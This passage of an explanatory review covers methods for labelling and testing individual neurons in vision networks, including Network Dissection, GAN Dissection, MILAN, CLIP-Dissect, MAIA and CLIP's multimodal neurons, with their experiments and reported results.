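The percentages are higher than they would be for a whole layer because they leave out neurons that nobody could describe. At conv5, 71% of 194 neurons is about 138, or 54% of the layer's 256 neurons. At conv1, the corresponding share is 22%. Even at conv5, raters accepted only 39% of texture labels, compared with 75% of object labels. Some disagreements are mild. For one neuron, for example, the program chose "crosswalk" and a person had written "horizontal lines".

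Raters who see only the most active regions can also be wrong. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to networks that generate images, and ran a similar check on 512 neurons in a generator of living rooms. People agreed on a word for 201 of them. The program gave 154 of those 201 a confident label, and raters accepted 149 of the labels. In one of the five rejected cases, people had called a neuron "sofa" after seeing its top 20 images, while the program had called it "ceiling" after measuring 1,000. The neuron was mostly active on ceilings in the larger sample, so the program was arguably right. The program had no confident label for the other 47 of the 201 neurons. One of these responded to the white bars above and below a letterboxed picture, which were not among the program's concepts.

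### The rotation test

Bau and colleagues set out two hypotheses for why a single neuron might match a human concept. The first is that most directions (weighted combinations of the layer's neurons) are interpretable, so a neuron matches a concept only because almost any combination would. This was the default view at the time, since Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that random combinations of neurons looked as meaningful as single ones. The second hypothesis is that interpretable directions are unusual, and training lines them up with individual neurons.

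To decide between them, the researchers took the 256 neurons in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes and mixed their activations. If $r = f(x)$ is the list of activations at one position, the mixture is

$$r' = Qr, \qquad Q^{\top}Q = I$$

where $Q$ is a random rotation matrix. Each of the 256 new values is a weighted combination of all the old ones. With only two neurons, one for beds and one for lamps, a rotation by 45 degrees gives

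$$r'_1 = \frac{r_{\text{bed}} + r_{\text{lamp}}}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad r'_2 = \frac{r_{\text{lamp}} - r_{\text{bed}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The first new value is high for both beds and lamps, so its mask matches neither concept well. But the mixing loses no information, because $Q^{\top}$ undoes the rotation. If $g$ is the rest of the network, $g(Q^{\top}r')$ gives exactly the same output as before.

The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original, whereas under the first hypothesis it would have had about as many. The number of unique detectors fell steadily as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and found a drop in both.

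They also checked that a network can learn from rotated activations without being given $Q^{\top}$. They froze the lower layers of a scene classifier and retrained the upper ones from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it, so the upper layers did not depend much on concepts lining up with neurons.

The test is good evidence against the first hypothesis, and it justifies studying neurons rather than arbitrary combinations of them. But it compares neurons only with random directions, so it does not rule out that a direction found by searching could match a concept better than any neuron does. The rotated layer also had about a fifth as many detectors as the original, so some random directions do match concepts.

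Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from about 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of unique detectors. A network's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many of its neurons have simple labels. Bau and colleagues suspect that the technique makes it easy for the network to rotate its activations as it learns.

### Removing neurons from a scene classifier

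IoU measures where a neuron is active, and a neuron could match snow perfectly without affecting any answer. In 2020 Bau and colleagues therefore removed neurons from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier, which has 512. For each kind of scene, they ranked the neurons by how much accuracy fell on the training images when they removed each one alone. They then removed groups of neurons and measured accuracy on new images. Removing 20 neurons did even more damage to accuracy on ski resorts than removing the four in the earlier example:

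| Neurons left in the layer | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

The other scenes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important neurons for a scene lowered accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average, close to guessing, while removing the 492 least important lowered it by only 3.6 points. The network thus relies on a small group of neurons to recognise each scene. The researchers chose these groups by how much their removal lowered accuracy, not by their labels, so the table does not show that the concepts matter. Separate evidence for that is that neurons important to many scenes tended to match a concept more closely than neurons important to one scene or none.

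Images designed to fool the classifier are further evidence that the detectors contribute to its decisions. The researchers altered a photograph of a ski resort too slightly for people to notice, but the classifier called it a bedroom. Activations fell in the detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in those for beds, heads and sofas. Across more than 1,000 such attacks, the neurons that changed most were the ones the researchers had already identified as important to the original and false answers. Such consistent changes would be hard to explain if the detectors merely accompanied the classifier's decisions.

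### Adding and removing objects in generated images

Image generators offer a more direct test, because any change is visible in the picture. *GAN Dissection* studies generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn lists of random numbers into images. A GAN is trained to produce images that a second network, which learns to separate real images from generated ones, classifies as real. Its neurons are active before the picture exists, so a "tree neuron" is active where trees will appear, rather than detecting trees already in an image.

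Bau and colleagues tested whether such neurons cause the objects that they match. They set a group of neurons $U$ to zero to produce one image, $x_a$, and forced the same group to a high value to produce another, $x_i$. The average causal effect on concept $c$ is the difference in how much of the concept the two images contain:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

Here $s_c$ marks the pixels that show the concept. Another network, trained to label every pixel of an image, does the marking.

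In the 2020 study, the team removed the 20 neurons that best matched trees from a generator of church scenes. Across 10,000 images, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and the generator filled in walls and windows that the trees had hidden. This is stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy, because the change was specific to the concept the neurons matched. But almost half the tree pixels remained, so other neurons must also help produce trees.

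In a model that generates images of conference rooms, switching off sets of 20 neurons removed most of the people, curtains and windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Bau and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to treat chairs as essential to a conference room. Windows were similarly hard to remove from bedrooms.

The effect of activating neurons also depends on the surroundings. When the team activated 20 door neurons at a spot on a building, the generator drew a door of a suitable size and style. Activating the same neurons in the sky or on a tree produced nothing, because later layers suppressed the change. "Door neurons" is therefore a fair name for what they contribute, although activating them is not always enough to produce a door.

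The method also helped repair a generator. The researchers spent about ten minutes looking through the top ten images for each of 512 neurons, and found 20 neurons associated with visible flaws. Removing these 20 neurons lowered the Fréchet inception distance, which measures the statistical difference between generated and real images, from 43.16 to 27.14. Removing 20 random neurons left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired images to the originals 72.4% of the time.

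### The dispute over selective neurons

These experiments seem to conflict with Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, who had warned that studying selective neurons might mislead. They asked whether neurons that respond mainly to one class matter more to a network than others do. For each neuron, they took its average activation on the class that excites it most, $\mu_{\max}$, and its average on all the other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$, and computed

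$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

This selectivity score is 0 for a neuron with the same average activity on every class and 1 for a neuron that is active for only one. They then removed neurons one at a time and measured the damage. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less. Most of that correlation came from the early layers. In an ImageNet classifier, selective neurons were also no more important than others.

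Zhou and colleagues' study, which removed the bed neuron, was a reply to this, and it found the same pattern in other neurons. Removing one neuron from an AlexNet scene classifier never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. But for more than half the neurons in the fifth layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and removing the waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on its class by 50. Removing more selective neurons did more damage to the worst-affected class.

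The largest drop among 365 classes will be sizeable by chance alone, especially with only 200 test images per class. But Zhou and colleagues made the same measurement for random rotated directions, where chance would inflate the largest drop just as much. Removing those directions did less damage to the worst-affected class, so their reply shows that many individual neurons matter to particular classes.

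Removing one neuron at a time can also miss the role of neurons that have substitutes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that removing two neurons together did more damage than the sum of removing each alone, as one would expect if they were partial substitutes. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this problem by changing how much selectivity the network learned in the first place. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

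$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity}$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. Discouraging selectivity raised the accuracy of one network, a ResNet18 trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, by over 2 points. A CIFAR-10 network lost no accuracy when its average selectivity was cut by a factor of about 2.5, and only about 2 points when it was cut by a factor of about 20. Encouraging selectivity made every network worse. Discouraging it also reduced selectivity in combinations of neurons, so the networks had not simply moved it there from single neurons.

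The two sides answer different questions. Zhou and colleagues show that a network which has developed selective neurons relies on them for certain classes, while Leavitt and Morcos show that a network can work without them. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) argues more broadly that researchers should focus on properties spread across many neurons. That would be a reasonable way to study how a network computes its answers, but it doesn't undermine tested claims about single neurons.

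Selectivity for a class is also different from selectivity for a concept. A neuron that responds only to trees might have an average activation of 2 in half of all scene classes and 0 in the rest. Its activation would then be 2 for its top class and about 1 on average for the others, so its selectivity index would be only about 1/3. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features, and that their conclusions might not extend to it. Since the best-labelled neurons in the 2020 study were important to many scenes, the index may well underrate the neurons that Network Dissection finds.

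### Larger vocabularies and weaker activations

Later versions of the method address its two most obvious limits, the fixed list of concepts and the use of only the top 0.5% of activations. For their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues replaced Broden's annotations with a segmentation model, a network that labels each pixel. It could recognise 1,825 concepts and worked on images that nobody had annotated, including generated ones. They also raised the share of activations in the mask to 1%. However, the segmentation model's labels are less reliable than Broden's annotations. Its average IoU was 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts, so an imperfect match may reflect errors in the segmentation rather than the neuron's response.

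La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, remove the fixed list altogether. The user types in any concepts of interest, and an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which matches regions of an image to text, finds them. The program can also combine up to three concepts into a label such as "cat or dog". The advantage is clearest for specialised networks. La Rosa and Gilpin tested 2,048 neurons in a classifier of bird species, for which they had no suitable human annotations. They compared three sources of masks, and 100 people rated how relevant the resulting labels were to the task, from 1 (none of the concepts) to 5 (all of them):

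| Source of the concept masks | Average IoU, highest activations | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotations of general scenes | 0.052 | 1.51 |
| Segmentation model with a fixed list | 0.029 | 2.59 |
| Open-vocabulary segmentation model | 0.077 | 4.30 |

The human annotations did badly because they belonged to the wrong kind of images. One label they produced for the bird classifier was "pool table", which has nothing to do with birds, yet its IoU of 0.328 was higher than the best ResNet-152 detectors achieved in the 2017 study. An IoU score is therefore only meaningful for images like those the network was built to handle.

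The choice of vocabulary affects the labels even on suitable images. La Rosa and Gilpin labelled 512 neurons in a scene classifier twice, first using human annotations and then the open-vocabulary model. Only 56% of the labels for the highest activations agreed. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player" for what was probably the same object. In other cases, neither vocabulary had a word for the visual pattern that the images shared. Users can add missing concepts, and adding "shop" and "shop window" improved the score of a neuron previously labelled "trade name". But segmentation models are still poor at finding abstract patterns, so the neurons that researchers could not describe using Broden may remain hard to label.

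La Rosa and colleagues divided each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges and labelled each range separately. Labels became more specific as activations rose. In the lowest range, many neurons had nearly the same label, often a mixture of colours and backgrounds such as "sky or blue", which probably reveals little about individual neurons. However, activations below the top 0.5% should not all be ignored. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports an experiment that masked different ranges of activation and recorded how often the network's predictions changed. Masking the highest activations had about the same effect as masking lower ones. A label based only on the top activations therefore describes just part of what the neuron passes to the rest of the network.

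All these versions focus on convolutional networks. In principle, the same calculation would work for a neuron's activation map in a vision transformer. But attention mixes information between patches, so a neuron could activate at a patch of grass in response to a dog elsewhere in the image. It would then have a low IoU with "dog" even if only dogs activated it.

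## MILAN: describing neurons in sentences

Even with an open vocabulary, someone has to think of the right concepts first, and many neurons respond to something that takes a phrase to describe. One neuron in a scene classifier is active on grass near animals but not on grass alone. The labels "grass" and "animal" don't fully describe it, even joined with "and", because they leave out "near". Other neurons respond to text on screens, splashes of water or the top edges of horizontal objects. Longer lists help only to a point, because there are too many possible phrases to write down. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced MILAN ("mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons"), a system that composes the description itself.

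### How MILAN chooses a description

MILAN starts with the 15 images that activate a neuron most. In each image it keeps the regions where the activation is above the neuron's 99th percentile. These regions, called $E$, are all the information about the neuron that MILAN uses.

A captioning model then estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person who saw these regions would write the description $d$. The first part of the model, an image classifier, turns each of the 15 images into one list of numbers by summing its own activations inside the highlighted regions. It does this at five depths, so the list covers both fine texture and whole objects. The second part writes a description one word at a time and can draw on different images for different words. A separate language model estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would write $d$ regardless of which neuron they were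 describing.

The most probable description is often accurate but too general. People described the regions for the screen-text neuron simply as "text", for example. MILAN therefore looks for the description with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more likely $d$ becomes once the regions are known:

$$\mathrm{pmi}(d; E) = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

In practice this formula goes too far. It penalises every common word, including "the" and "on", so the winning descriptions tend to be ungrammatical. Hernandez and colleagues reduced the penalty with a weight $\lambda$, which they set to 0.2:

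$$\mathrm{wpmi}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

Made-up probabilities for the screen-text neuron show the effect of both formulas:

| Description | $p(d \mid E)$ | $p(d)$ | PMI | Weighted PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.69 | −1.15 |
| text on screens | 0.10 | 0.001 | 4.61 | −0.92 |
| screen text glowing | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | −4.14 |

Plain captioning would choose "text", which has the highest probability given the regions. PMI would choose the garbled third phrase because almost nobody writes it. Weighted PMI chooses "text on screens". With $\lambda = 0.2$, the preference for specific phrases is mild. A phrase 100 times rarer than its rival is chosen only if the captioning model gives it at least 40% of the rival's probability. MILAN cannot score every possible sentence, so it ranks only 50 candidates to which the captioning model gives high probability.

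### The MILANNOTATIONS dataset

Both models need examples of people describing what several image regions have in common. Existing caption collections describe one whole scene at a time, so the team collected its own dataset, MILANNOTATIONS. It covers about 20,000 neurons in seven networks. Three people described each neuron, which gave about 60,000 descriptions.

| Network | Training images | Neurons | Agreement between people |
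|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (classifier) | ImageNet | 1,152 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet (classifier) | Places365 | 1,376 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152 (classifier) | ImageNet | 3,904 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152 (classifier) | Places365 | 3,904 | 0.17 |
| BigGAN (image generator) | ImageNet | 3,744 | 0.26 |
| BigGAN (image generator) | Places365 | 4,992 | 0.24 |
| DINO (vision transformer) | ImageNet | 1,200 | 0.23 |

The annotators were online workers who had passed a short test. They saw the 15 images with the active regions highlighted and summarised them in one sentence, which took about 30 seconds and paid 8 cents. The agreement figures are BERTScores, which measure how similar the words of two texts are in meaning and equal 1 for identical texts.

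Agreement was low. Three people described one ResNet-152 neuron as "long, thin objects", "brown snakes" and "chains, poles and animals". All three descriptions could be fair summaries of the same pictures, so people can disagree without any of them being wrong. A neuron in this dataset therefore has no single correct description against which to mark a machine's answer.

### Performance on unfamiliar networks

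MILAN is only useful if it works on networks that nobody has annotated. To test this, Hernandez and colleagues trained it on part of the dataset and compared its output with the human descriptions of the rest:

| Neurons used for testing | BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Other neurons in the same network | 0.28 to 0.52 |
| A network with another architecture | 0.28 to 0.35 |
| Networks trained on other images | 0.30 to 0.33 |
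| Networks trained for another task | 0.27 to 0.34 |

When trained on convolutional networks and tested on the vision transformer, MILAN scored 0.34, no worse than when trained and tested on different convolutional networks. The hardest case was training on image generators and testing on classifiers. In a separate test, the team held out one classifier at a time and trained on everything else. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on the four classifiers, compared with 0.27 to 0.34 for the same captioning model without the PMI step and 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection.

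These scores are higher than the agreement between people, perhaps because short, common phrases overlap more with what a person writes. MILAN's descriptions average 2.7 words, against 4.5 for the human ones, and use about 1,000 different words, where people used 4,600. Hernandez and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check and do not treat it as direct evidence that the descriptions are reliable.

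MILAN has several known kinds of failure. It mislabels things that were missing from its training data, and in one case called brass instruments noodle dishes. It may also give vague descriptions, such as "similar color patterns", or describe the surroundings of the highlighted regions. For a neuron that responded to dog faces and cupcakes, it mentioned only the dogs. This last error matters most for polysemantic neurons, because readers of a fluent but partial description cannot tell that anything is missing.

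### Ablating neurons by the wording of their descriptions

Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN's descriptions to rank the neurons it described in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They ranked them in seven ways, such as by the number of adjectives in the description, its length, or how different in meaning its two least similar words were. They then removed neurons in the order of each ranking, 2% at a time, measured the network's accuracy, and compared the results with removal in random order.

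Removing neurons whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions before other neurons made accuracy fall much faster than removing neurons in random order. These tend to be neurons for attributes ("red") and spatial relations ("on top of"). Removing neurons with very dissimilar words in their descriptions did less damage than random removal. However, adjective neurons are most common in early layers, and dissimilar-word neurons are most common in late ones. Later layers depend on early ones, so depth could explain at least part of the difference, and random removal does not control for depth.

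Neurons whose descriptions contain dissimilar words can still cause errors. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* gives the example of a neuron described as responding to both animals and vehicles, which is strongly connected to the classifier's outputs for "amphibian" and "jeep". When the researchers pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the classifier classified the result as "amphibian".

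### Finding face neurons after faces are blurred

Some researchers blur every face in a training set to protect the people in it. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether networks trained on such images still develop neurons for faces. They ran MILAN on 12 classifiers trained on a blurred version of ImageNet and on the same architectures trained on the original. They selected neurons whose descriptions contained "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth", and checked them by hand using unblurred images.

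Blurring reduced the number of face-selective neurons by a third, from 213 in the ordinary models to 142 in the blurred ones. Several neurons in the blurred models seemed to prefer women's faces or Asian faces. Both counts are probably too low, because the researchers checked only neurons whose descriptions contained one of the five words.

### Removing neurons that read misleading text

In the third application, the researchers tried to repair a classifier. They took ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 training images each and printed the correct class name in the corner of half the images. A ResNet-18 trained on these images could partly rely on the printed text. Its accuracy was 69.9% on test images without misleading text, but fell to 58.8% when every test image carried a random class name.

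MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons. The researchers removed these neurons one by one, starting with those that mattered least for accuracy on images like the training set. After 13 removals, accuracy on the misleading images rose by 4.9 points, recovering a little under half of the loss. Applying the same procedure to all neurons gained less than one point, so the descriptions helped identify which neurons to remove.

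The choice to remove 13 neurons was based on accuracy on the misleading images, which someone repairing a real system would not have. A stopping rule that used only ordinary validation images removed eight neurons and raised accuracy by 3.1 points.

### CLIP-Dissect

MILAN's main drawback is that it depends on human descriptions, so a network for a very different kind of image might need a new set. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaced the captioning model with CLIP, which was already trained on pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP turns an image or a text into a vector, and the vectors are similar when the text fits the image.

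The method needs a set of unlabelled images and a list of candidate words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP scores how well each word fits each image. The target network processes the same images, and the program records the neuron's average activation on each. It then gives the neuron the word that best fits its most activating images, using the same kind of criterion as MILAN:

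$$\mathrm{score}(t, k) = \log p(t \mid B_k) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

Here $B_k$ is the set of images that activate neuron $k$ most, and $t$ is a candidate word. The second term is an average over the other neurons in the layer, so a word that fits every neuron's top images gets a lower score. The version that worked best uses the top 100 images and gives slightly less weight to each lower rank.

CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in just under 4 minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and more than 4 hours for Network Dissection. To measure accuracy, Oikarinen and Weng used the classifier's output neurons, whose correct labels are the class names. Given the 1,000 ImageNet classes as candidates, CLIP-Dissect chose the correct one for 95% of these neurons. Output neurons are an easy case, though, because each is trained to respond to one named class. For 500 randomly chosen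 neurons, people judged the description a good match 65.5% of the time.

CLIP-Dissect can label a neuron with a concept that appears in none of the images it uses. With a set of small photographs that included no dogs, it gave the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons. This is useful when suitable images are scarce, but it also means that a label may rest on CLIP's associations rather than on any picture of the thing named.

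The method again chooses labels from a list, though a very long one, and single words cannot express "grass near animals". It also does not account for where in the image a neuron is active, and it sometimes gives early neurons labels that are too high-level. *From Colors to Classes* (2025), which applies the method to vision transformers, adds a minimum score and leaves neurons below it unlabelled.

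### MAIA and labels tested on generated images

MILAN and CLIP-Dissect both rely on top-activating images, which can't show which feature a neuron responds to when several always appear together. With an image generator, researchers can test each feature separately. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) introduced Describe-and-Dissect, in which one model captions the most activating images and crops of them, and a GPT model condenses the captions into a few candidate labels. An image generator then makes pictures of each candidate, and the method selects the label whose pictures most strongly activate the neuron.

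*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, a GPT-4V agent that chooses its own experiments. MAIA writes small Python programs that can fetch the 15 images that most activate a neuron, generate new images from a text prompt, edit existing ones, and return the neuron's activation on each. To test whether a neuron responds to bow ties, for example, it can generate images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child, or replace the bow tie with a plain shirt and check whether the activation falls. It then revises its hypothesis and runs another experiment.

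The team tried MAIA on 100 neurons in each of three networks: a ResNet-152, the DINO transformer and CLIP's image encoder. In all three, MAIA's descriptions were better than MILAN's at predicting which new images would activate a neuron, and were often as good as those of human experts with the same tools. The researchers also built 85 artificial "neurons" out of a segmentation model, so that they knew the correct description of each. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two, and some to a concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges found MAIA's description closer to the truth than MILAN's in 73% of comparisons, and closer than the experts' in 53%.

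MAIA did worse when either the real images or the image generator was removed, so the two kinds of evidence complement each other. A better image generator improved the results, which suggests that the tools limited MAIA's performance.

In another experiment, a classifier of four dog breeds had learned to rely on backgrounds because each breed appeared with its own kind of scenery. MAIA examined 50 informative neurons and kept 22 that seemed to respond to the dog whatever the background. Training a new final layer on those 22 raised accuracy on reshuffled backgrounds from 73.1% to 83.7%. When a standard statistical method chose the 22 neurons instead, accuracy was 75.7%, or 86.5% with balanced training data, which MAIA did not have.

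The agent still needs supervision. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that it draws conclusions from too few images and tends to confirm its first guess, and that the image generator sometimes fails to produce what the agent requested. Their remedies include having a fresh copy of GPT-4V describe the results without being given the hypothesis. A successor called SAIA, from *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), can reuse the results of earlier experiments in later code. Such agents no longer need a large commercial model. *AnyBottle* (2026) runs a version of MAIA on small local models and makes it choose a final label after 25 rounds.

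### Methods from 2026

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) keeps MAIA's cycle of guessing and testing but follows a mostly fixed procedure. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. A small language model uses these names and their scores to propose a new concept. An image generator then makes five images of the concept, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best concepts, and the highest-scoring candidate becomes the neuron's label. For one neuron, the starting list included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the final label was "weightlifting". On average, a quarter of the final labels were not in the starting vocabulary.

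On *CoSy (2024)*, a benchmark that generates images of each label, LINE reached an average AUC of 0.95, against 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.76 for Describe-and-Dissect. The AUC is the probability that a picture of the label activates the neuron more than an unrelated picture does. This test favours LINE because LINE searches for the labels whose generated pictures activate the neuron most, using the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. LINE also came first overall when they measured how well labels predicted activations across real photographs, but Describe-and-Dissect beat it on both networks trained on places.

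LINE can find one meaning of a polysemantic neuron and miss the others. A poor starting list can also keep it from getting close to the right concept. For example, it never found "graduation attire" for one neuron because none of the ImageNet names it started with was related.

Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, attack the problem of objects that occur together. If cats often sit in cartons, the top images of a carton neuron are full of cats, and a captioning model may well answer "cat". For each top image $x^+$, their method finds the most similar image $x^-$ that activates the neuron less than average, such as a cat without a carton. It then subtracts what the two share from the CLIP vector $\phi(x^+)$:

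$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\,\langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-)\rangle\,\phi(x^-)$$

Suppose that CLIP vectors had only two components, one for cartons and one for cats. A cat in a carton might be (0.6, 0.8), and a cat alone (0, 1). Before the subtraction, "cat" is the better label. The subtraction gives (0.6, 0) with $\gamma = 1$ and (0.6, 0.4) with $\gamma = 0.5$, so "carton" is the better label in both cases. The program averages the resulting vectors over the top images, giving more weight to higher activations, and chooses the label whose CLIP vector best fits the average.

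Pictures generated from its labels activated neurons about 6% more strongly than pictures generated from CLIP-Dissect's labels. Its labels predicted activations across ordinary photographs less well than those of Linear Explanations, a method that fits the whole range of activations. The subtraction can also remove too much. In one case the comparison images showed other animals in the same habitat as elephants, and the label changed from "elephant" to "elephant tree", a plant. This risk is greatest when all the images look alike. On photographs of skin lesions, full subtraction did worse than CLIP-Dissect, but half subtraction did slightly better than CLIP-Dissect when the candidate labels also came from contrasting images.

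Contrasting images help language models propose labels, too. Bouanani and colleagues asked models for 600 labels for 200 directions in CLIP. The models produced an average of 390 different labels when given only the top images, and 529 when also given contrasting images. Neither 2026 study tests its method against the other's, so it is unclear which is stronger. Their improvements could probably be combined, since LINE changes how a program searches for labels and contrastive projection changes the evidence for them.

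All these methods mainly look for what raises a neuron's activation. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) also describes what lowers it, for neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. The study generated images from both kinds of description and tested them on digital twins, models that predict a real neuron's response. In area V4, images from the activating descriptions drove 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. Images from the suppressing descriptions drove 97.6% below the 5th percentile. Random images produced either effect in only about 10%. In V1, an earlier area, activating descriptions worked about as well, but suppression was harder to put into words.

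## Neurons for people, topics and objects in CLIP

CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to label the neurons of other networks, but researchers have also studied CLIP's own neurons. Some of them respond to more abstract things than the neurons of an ordinary classifier, probably because of how CLIP learns. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe the training in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. The image encoder and text encoder, which produce the vectors that CLIP-Dissect compares, trained together on 400 million images with accompanying text. Each training step used 32,768 pairs and adjusted the weights to make the vectors of matching pairs more similar and those of all other combinations less similar. The similarity between image $I$ and text $t$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

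$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t) = \frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\, M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\,\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing the photograph's vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest phrase. Captions on the internet name people, places, brands and moods, so a feature for any of these can help CLIP match images with text, whereas telling one politician from another doesn't help a model classify ImageNet images.

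### One neuron for photographs, drawings and written names

In 2005, neuroscientists reported cells in the human brain that responded to one person, such as the actress Halle Berry, whether the patient saw a photograph, a drawing or her written name. Goh, Olah and colleagues found similar neurons in CLIP (*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2021). They studied the last convolutional layer of four CLIP models whose image encoder is a ResNet, a type of convolutional network. Most of their results come from a medium-sized model, RN50-x4, which has 2,560 neurons in that layer.

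Neuron 244 responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to an image of the word "spider". By comparison, a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects people responds to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

To find such neurons, Goh and colleagues used top-activating images, feature visualisation and pictures of English words. Because a single optimised image can miss or blend some of a neuron's facets, the team steered feature visualisation towards a chosen theme, such as faces or logos. They first trained a linear classifier to recognise the theme from the activations of lower layers, and then searched for the image $x$ that maximises

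$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the lower-layer activations, $f$ computes the chosen neuron's activation from them, and $w$ is the classifier's weights. The second term rewards lower-layer activity that fits the theme, but only to the extent that it affects the neuron.

One neuron responds to Donald Trump, and the researchers found a counterpart in every CLIP model they examined. As in the study of curve detectors, someone sorted about 650 images into categories without seeing their activations. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, including caricatures, effigies and campaign hats. Images of colleagues such as Mike Pence produced weaker activations. Before the ReLU, photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags consistently gave values at least 4 standard deviations below zero.

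Another neuron responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". Its strongest activations come from flags, country names and other national symbols, but its medium activations seem to depend mainly on the ethnicity of the people in the picture. Someone checking the model for bias could miss this by looking only at the top images.

The researchers sorted the neurons they found into families by hand:

| Family | What activates its neurons |
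|---|---|
| Regions | Place names, architecture, wildlife, and the region's position on an unlabelled world map |
| Emotions | Facial expressions, body language, drawings, and words such as "joy" |
| Fictional universes | Characters and ideas from one story world, such as *Star Wars* |
| Time | Signs of a season, a day, a year or an era |
| Colours | For yellow, the colour itself and the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon" |
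| Typography | Letter patterns such as the ending "-ing" |

Other families cover religions, brands, holidays, art styles and counting. In a sample of 50 neurons from the layer, the team judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic, and could not yet interpret the other 6%. Because the sample is small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. The researchers also relied on their own judgement of whether a theme was clear, which is an easier test than predicting how a neuron will respond to new images.

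CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise with a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated one. Places can also lack a dedicated neuron. According to OpenAI, CLIP often recognises photographs taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron, nor a neat combination of neurons for ideas such as "California" and "city".

Goh and colleagues studied such combinations for emotions by identifying the image neurons that contribute most to a match with sentences such as "I feel bored". For "bored", the main ones were neurons for relaxed and grumpy expressions. When they artificially raised the activation of the top neuron for each emotion word while CLIP processed a blank image, the match with that word improved. This is direct evidence that CLIP uses these neurons, although the experiment tests only the last step before the output.

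### Misclassification caused by written words

A neuron that responds to both an object and its name creates an obvious weakness, because a written name may make CLIP report an object that isn't there. Goh and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by printing a short text at eight fixed positions on each one. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's activations then named the object:

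| Printed text | Target class | Pixels changed | Photographs assigned to the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

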